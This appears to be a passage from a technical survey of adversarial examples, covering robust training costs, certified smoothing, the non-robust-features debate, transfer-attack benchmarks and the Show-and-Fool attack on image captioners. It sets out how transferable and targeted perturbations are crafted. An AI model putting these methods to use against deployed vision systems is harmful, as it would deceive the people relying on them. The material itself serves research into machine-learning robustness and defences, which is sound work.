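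### The cost in clean accuracy

Training against PGD lowered the clean accuracy of the wide CIFAR-10 network from 2017 by 7.9 points. Bunzel measured this loss more broadly by comparing 186 robust models from RobustBench with ordinary ones. For ℓ∞ attacks, the robust models' clean accuracy was lower than that of ordinary models with the same or a similar architecture by an average of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10, 17.5 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. About half the comparisons use a similar architecture rather than the same one. With exact matches only, the CIFAR-100 gap shrinks to 14.0 points and the others hardly change. The gaps between robust models and the best ordinary model of any kind are 12.0, 29.5 and 17.9 points, but these include differences in architecture and pretraining.

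Making a classifier more robust to one kind of change can also make it less robust to another. Croce and colleagues give an example in which an ordinary classifier got 74.4% of heavily fogged CIFAR-10 images right, while three adversarially trained ones got between 22.0% and 38.8%. Adversarial training does help on average across the full set of corruptions.

The argument that some loss of accuracy is unavoidable uses an example in which images have one strong feature that indicates the right class 95% of the time, and 10,000 weak ones. Each weak feature averages +0.03 for one class and −0.03 for the other, with a standard deviation of 1. Averaging the weak features identifies the class 99.87% of the time. But an attacker who can shift every feature by 0.06 can change each mean from +0.03 to −0.03, so that the average indicates the wrong class.

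An attacked image with a correct strong feature then looks exactly like an unaltered image with a misleading one. The two have different labels, so no classifier can get both right. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% accuracy under this attack, while one that relies on the strong feature gets 95% with or without the attack. More training data can't help, because the matching images would still have different labels.

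Photographs may not resemble this example. People recognise most perturbed photographs, so the features that survive perturbation must carry a lot of information. More data has also narrowed the gap in practice. In late-2020 results on RobustBench's leaderboard, adding extra images when training a WideResNet-70-16 with the same method raised clean accuracy from 85.29% to 91.10% and robust accuracy from 57.14% to 65.87%. By 2023, another method using synthetic images had brought the same architecture to 93.25% clean and 70.69% robust accuracy.

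Bunzel's ordinary baseline for that architecture is 95.34%, which would put the remaining drop in accuracy at about 2 points, down from 10. The true gap is probably larger, since the baseline network was smaller and didn't have the extra data. Still, much of the drop measured in 2020 evidently came from a shortage of data, and any unavoidable part must be smaller than those early figures suggested.

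### Tested and proven robustness

The robust accuracies above are only upper bounds, but a proof can give a lower bound. Croce and Hein report both for one MNIST network at a budget of 0.3. AutoAttack left it with 93.96% accuracy, and a verification method had proved a robust accuracy of at least 93.32%, so the true figure lies between the two. Bounds this tight are hard to obtain for large networks, because the verifier has to account for every permitted perturbation in every layer.

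Randomised smoothing avoids analysing the layers. It adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to many copies of an image, classifies each copy, and returns the most common answer. If one class wins with probability p above one half, no perturbation with an ℓ2 length below

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

can change the smoothed answer. Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of normal draws fall. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.28 and R is about 0.64.

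The formula is easiest to derive for a flat decision boundary. If the image lies a distance d from the boundary, a noisy copy stays on the right side with probability Φ(d/σ). Setting this equal to p gives d = σΦ⁻¹(p), and a perturbation of that length can move the image onto the boundary, where the vote is even. A flat boundary is the worst case, so the same radius is safe for any classifier.

In practice, p is estimated from a finite number of noisy copies. If a lower confidence limit is used in place of the estimate, the guarantee holds with a chosen level of confidence, such as 99.9%. The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier, which needs many runs per image and must recognise pictures despite the noise.

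A radius of 0.64 is modest for this field. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so changing each by 8/255, or 8 levels, produces a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of about 1.74. The guarantee covers every perturbation of up to 2.9 levels per value, but only some of those that reach 8 levels. With the same noise, a radius of 1.74 would require p to exceed 0.9997. More noise increases the radius for a given p, but it also obscures more of the image, which tends to lower p. In 2020, Croce and Hein judged that provable defences, including smoothing, could not yet match adversarial training's tested robustness to large perturbations on datasets such as CIFAR-10.

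## The experiment on non-robust features and why attacks transfer

In the example with one strong feature and 10,000 weak ones, the classifier that attackers could fool was using real information. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the same is true of networks trained on photographs. Their main evidence comes from training a network on images that all look mislabelled.

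### Useful, robust and non-robust features

The paper defines a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry the picture looks. Suppose there are two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and f has mean 0 and variance 1 over all images. The feature is useful if

E[ y f(x) ] > 0

and robustly useful if this still holds under attack:

E[ min y f(x + δ) ] > 0, where the minimum is over all permitted δ

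A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition, but its average under attack is negative. For example, suppose furriness averages +0.5 for dogs and −0.5 for birds, and a permitted perturbation can shift it by 0.2. An attack reduces its usefulness from 0.5 to 0.3, which is still positive, so furriness is robust. A faint texture spread over thousands of pixels might be equally useful, but a perturbation of the same size might shift it by 0.8, because many small changes add up. Its average under attack would then be −0.3, so it would indicate the wrong class.

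Ordinary training gives a network no reason to prefer fur to faint texture. Ilyas and colleagues analysed this with two classes whose images follow bell curves. Suppose each image has only two numbers. The first averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The second averages +0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The most accurate rule weights each number by its mean divided by its variance, which gives weights of 1 and 40. This rule is right 98.7% of the time, compared with 84.1% for the first number alone. However, it reduces a typical image's distance from the boundary between the classes from 1 to 0.125.

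This is a tilted boundary like those Tanay and Griffin described, but they suspected that overfitting caused the tilt. Here the tilt makes the classifier more accurate on new images, so more data or better regularisation wouldn't remove it.

### Training on images that look mislabelled

To test the idea on CIFAR-10, the researchers trained an ordinary ResNet-50 and used it to perturb every training image towards a different class, then relabelled the image as that class. Each perturbation was limited to an ℓ2 size of 0.5, or about 2 intensity levels per value if spread evenly. They made one version of the dataset with target classes chosen at random and another in which the target was always the next class in the list, so every dog image was labelled "frog". Finally, they trained a new network on the relabelled images and tested it on ordinary images with the correct labels.

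| Training data | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random new class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, next class in the list | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet, which groups some ImageNet classes into nine kinds of animal, is harder to interpret because dogs make up 118 of its 203 original classes. A network that always predicted "dog" would score about 58% if the test images kept those proportions.

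The argument from the next-class version goes like this:

1. What a person can see in the training images predicts the wrong class, because every picture of a dog has the label "frog".
2. The perturbations are too small to change the robust features, which still indicate a dog.
3. A network that learned from those features would call ordinary dogs frogs and score close to 0% on the test.
4. If the perturbations only exploited quirks of the first network, they would contain nothing found in ordinary frog pictures, and a network that learned from them would do no better than chance.
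5. The new network scored 43.7%, so the perturbations must contain patterns that also help to identify ordinary frogs.

The controls support this interpretation. When Ilyas and colleagues made the perturbations with an adversarially trained network instead, the new network scored 5.8% on the correct labels and 65.5% on the shifted ones, so it had mostly learned the shifted labels, such as "frog" for dogs. The network trained on the original perturbations gave the shifted answer only 16.2% of the time. Its accuracy on the correct labels was also nearly the same on CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of test images (44%, compared with 43.7%).

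The random-class version is weaker evidence. Dog shapes there don't predict any particular label, so even a slight frog-like change to a robust feature can teach the network something. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, trained a linear classifier on ten provably robust features alone. It scored 23.5% after training on the random-class data and 6.81% on the next-class data. Robust features therefore explain some of the 63.3%, but Goh found no sign that they contribute to the 43.7%. (He compares his 23.5% with a total of 88%, which seems to be the Restricted ImageNet figure.)

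Another commentator, Eric Wallace, suggested that the new network might be copying the old one through its labels, a form of distillation. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, replied that the experiment also works when the two networks have different architectures, so the new one can't be recovering the old one's weights. They argued that if it is copying features, those features must be useful on ordinary images, or the new network would fail the test.

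In a companion experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the non-robust features. For each training image, they took an unrelated picture and altered it until the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network responded to it almost as it did to the training image. Ordinary training on the altered pictures produced a network with 85.4% clean accuracy and 48.2% robust accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 0.25. Ordinary training on the original training images gave 4.5% robust accuracy, and adversarial training gave 82.5%. Changing the training images can therefore make a network more robust without changing the training method, though not as robust as adversarial training does.

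### From shared features to transfer

Two networks trained on similar photographs will probably learn many of the same non-robust features, so a perturbation that adds frog-like patterns to a photo of a dog should fool both. This would explain the finding by Szegedy and colleagues that even networks trained on separate halves of a dataset share errors.

Ilyas and colleagues tested a consequence of this idea. If an architecture readily learns the features that ResNet-50 uses, it should learn well from ResNet-50's perturbations and also be easy to fool with them. They trained five architectures on the next-class dataset and measured each one's accuracy on ordinary images. They then measured how often ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled normally trained networks of the same architectures. The architectures that were more accurate after training on the next-class dataset were also fooled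 more often, in both untargeted and targeted attacks. But five architectures are too few to distinguish this explanation from a more general one, in which any relevant similarity to ResNet-50 might produce both the higher accuracy and the greater vulnerability.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, provided a more direct test by building perturbations that don't transfer. He attacked one network, f, while keeping ten others, f₁ to f₁₀, correct. His attack minimises

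L(f, x + δ, target class) + average of L(fᵢ, x + δ, true class)

He then tested the perturbed images on a newly trained network that had not been used in the attack. He also repeated the next-class experiment with these images.

| Perturbation | Reaches the target on f | Reaches the target on a new network | Trained on the perturbed images: accuracy on correct labels | Accuracy on shifted labels |
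|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, ordinary PGD | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| ℓ∞, Nakkiran's attack | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| ℓ2, ordinary PGD | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| ℓ2, Nakkiran's attack | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

So some adversarial examples do exploit quirks of one network. Engstrom and colleagues accept this and say they never meant to rule it out. They claim that useful non-robust features also exist and that standard attacks exploit them, so fixing the quirks won't eliminate adversarial examples. They also point out that Nakkiran's perturbations don't fool other networks, and that a network trained on them doesn't learn to classify ordinary images. Their explanation of transfer predicts both results.

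The reply seems right, but the second test has a possible confound. Nakkiran's loss also pushes the image towards its true class on the other ten networks, which may add dog-like patterns to a dog labelled "frog" and so help the new network learn the shifted labels. The ordinary ℓ∞ results also weaken the reply's further claim that networks prefer the non-robust features in this experiment, because the new network's predictions followed the visible shapes more often than the perturbations. Nakkiran's budgets were larger than those of Ilyas and colleagues (the ℓ2 budget was five times as large), so the accuracies aren't directly comparable.

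Nakkiran also built a dataset in which, by his account, no feature is non-robust. Every image is nearly all black or nearly all white, with slight pixel noise and 10% of the labels wrong. A simple classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. But a ResNet-18 trained until it had memorised almost all the wrong labels changed its answer on nearly every test image when pixels could change by up to 0.01. The network was robust when training stopped after one pass through the data, so in this case the vulnerability does come from overfitting.

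### Do the features help other kinds of learning?

A pattern could help a network classify images but be of little use for other tasks. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, tested this by building image sets that contained only the robust or only the non-robust features of supervised classifiers. They trained encoders on these sets with several methods and fitted a linear classifier to each encoder's output. Each score below is an accuracy divided by the same method's accuracy on the original images.

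| Images and learning method | Robust features | Non-robust features |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny-ImageNet, supervised classification | 0.880 | 0.645 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, diffusion model, which learns to remove noise | 0.861 | 0.141 |
| CIFAR-10, contrastive learning, which matches altered copies of the same image | 0.791 | 0.433 |

Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one learning method. This doesn't contradict the 43.7% result, because that experiment was about supervised classifiers. But it limits the explanation of transfer, since networks that learn in different ways may share few of these features. In fact, they found that adversarial examples hardly transferred between learning methods. However, they extracted all the features from supervised classifiers, so a contrastive network may well have non-robust features of its own that this test would miss.

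They also questioned the companion experiment, because networks trained on the "robust" images showed limited robustness to AutoAttack. Their test used the ℓ∞ norm, while Ilyas and colleagues had built and tested their robust dataset with ℓ2 attacks, so part of the drop may come from the change of norm.

### Dimples and overlapping features

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, explain adversarial examples by how the decision boundary moves during training. In their model, all realistic images lie on a surface, like a sheet of paper in a room. In the first phase of training, the boundary moves until it lies almost along the sheet. In the second, it develops shallow dimples that put each training image on the correct side, passing just above the cats and just below the dogs. The shortest way to make the network label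 a cat as a dog is then a tiny step off the sheet, which looks to a person like noise and nothing like a dog.

This accounts well for the size and appearance of perturbations, but it doesn't easily explain the relabelling result on its own. Learning about the directions off the sheet shouldn't help to classify ordinary photographs if they never vary in those directions. If they do vary there slightly, and differently for each class, the dimples may follow the same faint patterns that Ilyas and colleagues call non-robust features.

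The superposition account instead explains adversarial examples by how the network represents features internally. When a layer has more features than dimensions, it can't keep them all at right angles, so activating one feature changes the readings of others. With three features 120 degrees apart in two dimensions, fully activating one changes the reading of each of the others by −0.5. A real layer has many more features, and each pair may overlap only slightly. Suppose 400 features each overlap with "frog" by 0.05. Activating each by 0.05 raises the "frog" reading by 400 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 1, as much as fully activating the frog feature itself. The perturbation would be a mixture of 400 unrelated patterns, which is how *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* explains why perturbations look like noise.

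Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested the idea in synthetic settings where they controlled the amount of superposition. Superposition was enough to make the models vulnerable, and the perturbations that PGD found lined up with the best ones predicted from the overlaps. Models trained on similar data had similar overlaps, which would explain why attacks transfer between them. The experiments show that superposition can cause adversarial examples, but not how many of those in ordinary image classifiers it causes. Stevinson and colleagues present their account as a complement to explanations based on the data.

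### Averaging away what only one network sees

Whichever account of the shared weakness is right, an attacker who wants transfer should keep the part of the gradient that networks have in common. Write the input gradient of surrogate i as s + uᵢ, where s is common to all networks and uᵢ is specific to one. The average over k surrogates is

s + (u₁ + … + uₖ)/k

If the specific parts are unrelated and equally long, averaging k of them gives a vector shorter than each by a factor of √k, while s stays the same. Suppose s has length 1 and each specific part uᵢ has length 3 and is at right angles to s. The cosine similarity between the averaged gradient and s is then 0.32 with one surrogate, 0.55 with four and 0.80 with sixteen. Real networks also resemble each other in accidental ways, so the gain is smaller. Nakkiran's attack instead cancels what the networks share and keeps what is specific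 to one.

Transforming the input does something similar with a single surrogate. A perturbation that depends on the exact way the pixels line up with the surrogate's filters loses its effect when the image is resized or shifted. Averaging gradients over several transformed copies therefore favours patterns that remain effective after such changes, and these are more likely to fool another network.

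Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) reviewed over a hundred transfer attacks in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* and ran many of them under the same conditions. They used 1,000 ImageNet-style images, an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255 and, in most tests, ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The averages below cover the seven undefended victims (three convolutional networks and four transformers) and exclude the surrogate, which Wang and colleagues include in their own averages.

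| Untargeted attack | Main idea | Average success on the seven victims |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | one gradient step | 28.5% |
| I-FGSM | ten smaller steps | 19.6% |
| MI-FGSM | I-FGSM with momentum, which carries over part of earlier gradients | 34.3% |
| DIM | MI-FGSM on randomly resized and padded images | 50.9% |
| VMI-FGSM | MI-FGSM corrected with gradients from nearby images | 54.6% |
| DEM | average over several differently resized copies | 76.4% |
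| OPS | many transformations combined with random perturbations | 96.5% |

The ten-step attack fooled the surrogate on 99.6% of images, compared with 49.2% for FGSM, but it transferred worse. The extra steps fit the perturbation to details of the surrogate that other networks don't share. Momentum and averaging reduce this overfitting.

Several published improvements disappeared when the attacks were run with the same settings. For example, AI-FGTM and AdaMSI-FGM, both published after VMI-FGSM, averaged 31.5% and 37.7% on these victim models. Wang and colleagues blame comparisons that left out strong baselines.

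Using several surrogates clearly helps. Attacking four convolutional networks at once and averaging them raised the success rate on the four transformers to 54.4%, from 22.8% for MI-FGSM on ResNet-50 alone. Wang and colleagues' own results hardly support their conclusion that methods which adjust the weight given to each surrogate, or otherwise correct its gradient, beat plain averaging. The four methods they cite scored 54.2%, 54.1%, 39.7% and 55.3% on the same transformers. MBA reached 71.0% by sampling many variants of a surrogate's weights.

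The benchmark doesn't give every attack the same computing time, and many of the strongest attacks compute far more gradients per step than the older ones. Its success rate also counts every wrong answer, including any that the victim would have given without an attack. This matters most for the adversarially trained victim, which was wrong about 40% of the time even under the weakest attacks. Many of those errors would probably have occurred without an attack.

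Making a victim give one chosen answer is harder than making it give any wrong answer. OPS's success rate on the seven undefended victims fell from 96.5% to 23.7%. The best input-transformation attack was L2T, which learns which transformations to combine. It reached 77.6% with 300 steps, but only 0.2% on the adversarially trained network.

### One perturbation for many images

Averaging over images instead of networks gives a universal perturbation, a single δ that an attacker can add to almost any picture. Moosavi-Dezfooli and other researchers introduced these in 2017. One way to pose the problem is

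maximise over δ: average of L(x + δ, y) over many images, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The gradient of this average is the average of the images' own gradients, so directions that matter for only one image mostly cancel. In a linear classifier, nothing cancels, because adding δ changes the score by w·δ for every image. If the right class's lead is spread evenly between 0 and 10 across the images, a δ that lowers it by 7 fools 70% of them. A deep network's gradient changes from image to image, so a universal perturbation can use only what those gradients have in common. With the same size limit, it can't do better than the best perturbation made for each image separately.

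Ilyas and colleagues interpret universal perturbations as non-robust features that a network checks for in every picture. They cite work by Jetley, Lord and Torr, who found that networks need certain patterns to classify ordinary images, even though those patterns mean nothing to people and can cause errors.

### Can people see the features?

Ilyas and colleagues describe non-robust features as incomprehensible to humans, but people may be somewhat sensitive to them. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, computed perturbations on several networks at once and showed people the resulting images for less than a tenth of a second. Participants had to choose between two classes, and they picked the attacker's class more often than they did without the perturbation. The perturbations were larger than the usual 8/255,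 and the result doesn't show that they would fool someone with enough time to look.

*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) discusses a different kind of study, in which people agreed with a machine's labels for adversarial images at rates well above chance. This is weaker evidence of shared perception, because someone can work out how a machine might have labeled a picture without seeing it that way themselves.

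## Show-and-Fool, a targeted attack on an image captioner

A captioner outputs a sentence instead of a class label, so an attack designed for classifiers needs a new loss. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) adapted the Carlini–Wagner attack to captioners in *Attacking Visual Language Grounding with Adversarial Examples*. Their white-box attack, Show-and-Fool, made a captioner describe a photograph of a stop sign as "A brown teddy bear laying on top of a bed." The captioner was a public version of Show and Tell. Its encoder is the convolutional network Inception-v3, and its decoder is a recurrent network, which handles one word at a time and passes an internal state to the next step.

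### Why a caption is not a class label

A classifier has one logit for each class, so an attacker can pick a class and raise its logit. A captioner has logits for single words but none for a whole sentence. Treating each caption as a class doesn't help, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁴⁰ ten-word strings, and almost none of them would have a training image.

Captions with the same meaning would also count as different classes. Before the attack, the captioner's top-ranked caption for the stop sign was "A red stop sign sitting on the side of a road" and its second was "A stop sign on the corner of a street." A perturbation that swapped the two would change the output without making it wrong, so producing just any other caption is a poor goal. Chen and colleagues instead chose specific sentences as targets.

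The target must also be a sentence that the captioner can produce. For each photograph, the researchers used the caption that the model had generated for another, random photograph. Other kinds of sentence are harder. In *Exact Adversarial Attack to Image Captioning via Structured Output Learning* (2019), Xu, Wu and colleagues ran a small test on three captioners and got passive sentences from only one and relative clauses from none. The success rates below therefore apply to ordinary captions and are weak evidence about arbitrary sentences.

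### A margin for every word

Like the Carlini–Wagner attack, Show-and-Fool minimises c · loss(x + δ) + ‖δ‖₂² and uses tanh variables to keep pixel values in range, here from −1 to 1. The new part is the loss. Let S be the target sentence and zₜ(k) the logit of word k at step t, when the decoder has received the image and the target's earlier words. Then

loss = Σₜ max( max{zₜ(k) : k ≠ Sₜ} − zₜ(Sₜ), −κ )

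Each term is the Carlini–Wagner margin for one word. Once the target word leads by κ, its term stays at −κ and has no gradient, so the search works on the words that haven't got there yet. (The paper writes ε for κ, and sets it to 1 in the main tests.)

Suppose the target caption is "a teddy bear". Partway through the search, "a" leads by 4, "teddy" trails by 2, "bear" leads by 0.5 and the stop word leads by 3. The four terms are −1, 2, −0.5 and −1, and the gradient comes only from "teddy" and "bear". The captioner wouldn't output "teddy" yet, but "bear" already leads because the attacker supplies "teddy" as the previous word in the calculation.

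If every target word, including the stop word, has the highest logit at its step, greedy search must output the exact target, because each word it picks is the one that the attacker's calculation supplied to the next step. (The sum printed in the paper leaves out the stop word. Without it, the caption could run on past the target.)

Beam search offers no such guarantee, because it compares the probabilities of whole partial sentences. Take the target "a bear", and ignore the stop word:

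| First word | Second word | Probability of both |
|---|---|---|
| "a", 0.5 | "bear", 0.4 | 0.20 |
| "two", 0.4 | "dogs", 0.9 | 0.36 |

If "a" and "bear" are each the top choice at their step, greedy search outputs "a bear", while a beam search that keeps two partial sentences outputs "two dogs" instead. A larger κ makes such reversals less likely, and they become impossible once the target's total probability exceeds one half, because no rival can then be more probable at any step. Chen and colleagues evidently used beam search, since the paper lists the top three captions for its example images. Their published code includes a setting for the beam size. They counted an attack as a success only if the captioner's actual output matched the target, so these reversals don't inflate their results.

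### The softmax normaliser

The paper's derivation of the margin loss includes a step that isn't right. By the definition of softmax, the log-probability of a target word is

log p = zₜ(Sₜ) − log Σₖ exp(zₜ(k))

Chen and colleagues treat the second term, the normaliser, as a constant. If it were constant, maximising the sentence's probability would be the same as maximising its logits. But Xu, Wu and colleagues point out that the normaliser contains every logit, so it changes with the perturbation. Suppose the only words are "bear", with a logit of 5, and "sign", with a logit of 6. A perturbation that adds 3 to both logits raises the logit of "bear" to 8 but leaves its probability at 0.27.

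The margin loss doesn't need this step. The log-probabilities of two words at the same point in the caption contain the same normaliser, which cancels when they are subtracted, so the word with the higher logit is always more probable. In the example, "bear" trails by 1 before and after the perturbation, so the margin loss correctly shows no progress.

Xu, Wu and colleagues compared three objectives on one Show and Tell model, giving the distance the same weight in each. Maximising the target's logits alone produced the exact caption in 52.26% of attempts, minimising the margin loss in 65.86%, and maximising the full log-probability in 71.34%. They present the third as their own method, but for a complete caption it is the same objective as a log-probability loss that Chen and colleagues had also tested.

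In the original tests, the two losses did about equally well. The log-probability loss succeeded 95.4% of the time with a mean ℓ2 length of 1.858, and the margin loss succeeded 95.8% of the time with a mean of 2.213. Chen and colleagues still recommend the margin loss for general use, because the gradient of a softmax probability, p(1 − p), vanishes when p is near 0. That is a problem for a loss that uses p directly, but the derivative of log p with respect to the target's logit is 1 − p, which is close to 1 for an improbable word. Their argument for the margin loss is therefore weaker than they suggest.

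### Exact captions at half an intensity level

The main experiment used 1,000 photographs from the validation set of Microsoft COCO, a collection of captioned images. The search repeatedly multiplied c by ten until the attack succeeded, then tried smaller values.

The paper doesn't state the image size, but Inception-v3's standard input is 299 × 299 pixels, or 268,203 values. At that size, an ℓ2 length of 2.213 is a root-mean-square change of 2.213/√268,203 = 0.0043 per value. One intensity level is 2/255 = 0.0078 on this scale, so this change is about 0.54 of a level.

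| Goal | Success rate | Mean ℓ2 length | Root-mean-square change, in levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact caption | 95.8% | 2.213 | 0.54 |
| One keyword | 97.1% | 1.589 | 0.39 |
| Two keywords | 97.5% | 2.363 | 0.58 |
| Three keywords | 96.0% | 2.626 | 0.65 |

The perturbation lengths are averages over successful attacks only. An ordinary image file stores pixel values as whole numbers, so saving the picture would round many of these small changes to zero and enlarge others. The paper doesn't report a success rate for rounded images.

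The 4.2% of attacks that failed often still produced captions close to the target. With the largest c, the captioner's top five captions had an average BLEU-1 of 0.72 against the target. By comparison, captions from two different captioners for the same unaltered photograph scored only 0.65 against each other.

The search over c matters a good deal. Xu, Wu and colleagues used the same margin loss with a single fixed value of c and got a success rate of 65.86%, though on different photographs and targets. They also set κ to 10,000, the default in the published code, so the loss kept falling as the lead widened. This probably explains why their perturbations were larger, at about 0.86 of a level, despite the lower success rate.

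### Keywords without a fixed position

The second version of Show-and-Fool asks only that the caption contain certain words. For keywords K₁ to K_M, the loss is

Σⱼ minₜ max( max{zₜ(k) : k ≠ Kⱼ} − zₜ(Kⱼ), −κ )

The minimum selects the position where each keyword is closest to being the top-scoring word, and the gradient raises the keyword's score there. Because the attack has no target sentence to supply the earlier words at each position, it takes them from the captioner's original caption at first, then switches to the current caption every five steps. The keywords gradually appear in the caption.

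Two keywords can end up competing for the same position. Suppose "dog" is the second word of the caption and leads "cat" there by 0.2, while at the next-best position for "cat", the sixth, it trails the top word by 3. The terms for "dog" and "cat" are −0.2 and 0.2. Their sum of zero would suggest that the attack has nearly succeeded, but only one word can fill the second position. Chen and colleagues added a gate that replaces a keyword's margin with a very large number wherever another keyword already ranks first. The minimum for "cat" then moves to the sixth position, and the attack tries to raise "cat" there.

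When the attack targeted the keywords "dog", "cat" and "frisbee", the captioner generated "A dog and a cat are playing with a frisbee." for a photograph of a cake. The captioner supplied the other words from the patterns it had learned.

In the table, perturbations were longer on average for two or three keywords than for the full caption, which is odd because the keyword goal is easier to satisfy. The researchers took the keywords from a real caption, so any perturbation that produces that caption also satisfies the keyword goal. The shortest keyword perturbation therefore can't be longer than the shortest one for the full caption. The search must have had more difficulty with the keyword goal.

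### Fixing some words and leaving the rest free

Xu, Wu and colleagues studied a goal between these two, in which some positions in the caption must hold specific words and the rest are free. The probability of such a partial caption is the total probability of all the captions that complete it. A vocabulary of 10,000 words gives 10¹² ways to fill three gaps, so they used two approximations. The first considers the three most likely words for each gap and alternates between updating those words' probabilities and updating the image. The second fills the gaps with the most probable words it finds, then changes the image to make the completed caption more probable than its closest competitor.

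They tested both methods on Show-Attend-and-Tell, a captioner whose decoder concentrates on different parts of the image at each word. There were 5,000 targets:

| Free words | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First method | 99.3% | 91.5% | 75.9% | 56.0% |
| Second method | 98.1% | 91.3% | 84.7% | 75.3% |

The success rate falls as the goal gets looser, for the same reason as with the keywords. Each partial caption came from a complete caption, so an attacker who filled the gaps with the original words would have succeeded 99.3% of the time. In one failure, the target had the form "A … of people playing … game of soccer" and the output was "A small of people playing soccer in a field". The captioner filled the second gap with "soccer", which follows "playing" naturally, and the required "game of soccer" no longer fitted after it.

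On the older Show and Tell design, the first method produced complete captions only 44.0% of the time. Xu, Wu and colleagues attribute this to the decoder receiving image features only once, at the start, so the gradient for a late word has to pass back through all the earlier steps. Show-Attend-and-Tell supplies the features at every step. Consistent with this explanation, success fell at later word positions. But the design can't be the whole explanation, since another trained copy of Show and Tell gave 71.3% with a different trade-off, and Chen and colleagues reached 95.8%.

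### Transfer between captioners

Chen and colleagues also tested the perturbed images on Show-Attend-and-Tell. The two captioners often describe the same ordinary photograph in different words, so it would be unfair to require the exact target sentence from the second model. The researchers instead measured how closely the two models' captions match on ordinary photographs. If a perturbation worked fully on the second model, that model's caption should match the target about that closely.

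| Captions compared | BLEU-1 | BLEU-4 | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second model's captions for the perturbed and the original image | 0.339 | 0.066 | 0.110 |
| Second model's caption for the perturbed image, and the target | 0.534 | 0.245 | 0.232 |
| Both models' captions for the same original image | 0.649 | 0.352 | 0.300 |

METEOR is another word-matching score, which also accepts synonyms. The researchers obtained these results, their best, with κ raised to 10 and c set to 1,000. They describe the target scores as close to the ordinary disagreement and the examples as highly transferable.

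That is generous. Captions about different things still share words such as "a" and "on", so the first row shows roughly what an unrelated caption would score. On all three metrics, the target score is a little under two-thirds of the way from that baseline to full agreement. (The true share may be somewhat higher, because any failed transfers raise the scores in the first row.) The perturbations were also about ten times as long as in the main experiment, or about 5.4 levels per value. At 0.8 of a level, the second model's caption was still closer to the original than to the target, with BLEU-4 scores of 0.203 and 0.109. The two models are also closely related, with the same encoder design and the same training photographs.

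Attacks almost never transfer when the second model must produce the exact sentence. In a supplement to the 2019 paper, Xu, Wu and colleagues tried every pairing of three captioners and found success rates between 0% and 2.34%. They also note that captioners ordinarily disagree, and their perturbations were less than half as large as the ones in the table. The two studies suggest that a large enough perturbation can transfer the subject of a caption to a similar model, but not the wording.

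### Classifier attacks tried on the captioner

The most informative experiment in the Show-and-Fool paper tests whether fooling the encoder as a classifier is enough to fool the captioner. Chen and colleagues took 800 ImageNet images that Inception-v3 classified correctly and perturbed each towards a random class, using the Carlini–Wagner attack and I-FGSM, which applies FGSM in several small steps. Both attacks fooled the classifier on every image. The researchers then fed the perturbed images to Show and Tell.

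The test for success was lenient. A caption counted as a success if it contained any word from the target class's name or from up to five levels of broader categories. For "broccoli", "vegetable" or even "food" was enough.

| Attack on the classifier | Reaches the class | Caption contains a related word | Mean ℓ2 length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | 100% | 22.4% | 2.870 |
| I-FGSM | 100% | 34.5% | 15.596 |

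Both attacks made larger changes than Show-and-Fool had needed for exact sentences.

This happens because the classifier and the caption decoder use the embedding differently. The classifier's last layer multiplies the embedding by a weight matrix, and the label depends only on which of the resulting scores is largest. An attack on the label therefore only has to move the embedding across one boundary, and it can take the shortest route. The decoder receives the embedding instead of the label, including parts that had little or no influence on the class. Inception-v3's embedding has 2,048 numbers and its classifier has about 1,000 classes, so more than a thousand directions in the embedding have no effect on the class probabilities.

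In a simplified example, an image's embedding has three numbers: the classifier's score for "bus", its score for "broccoli", and a measure of whether the scene looks like a street, which the classifier ignores. A typical bus picture is at (4, 0, 6) and a typical broccoli picture is at (0, 4, 1). The attack moves the bus picture to (1.9, 2.1, 6), which changes the label to "broccoli". But the embedding is still closer to the typical bus (3.0 away) than to the typical broccoli (5.7 away), so a decoder trained on embeddings of ordinary photographs will probably still describe something on a street.

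A second likely cause is that the captioner's encoder no longer had the same weights as the ImageNet classifier. In the captioner that Google released in 2016, Vinyals and colleagues had fine-tuned the encoder together with the decoder, so that the embedding would carry details that classification doesn't need, such as colours. The attacks were probably computed on the original classifier, in which case some failed because they didn't transfer to the fine-tuned encoder.

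The percentages are also hard to judge because the paper lacks two controls. One is how often the captioner uses a related word for a real picture of the target class. If it rarely names the objects in ImageNet pictures, even a perfect attack would score low. The other is how often a related word appears with no attack, which could happen fairly often with categories as broad as "food".

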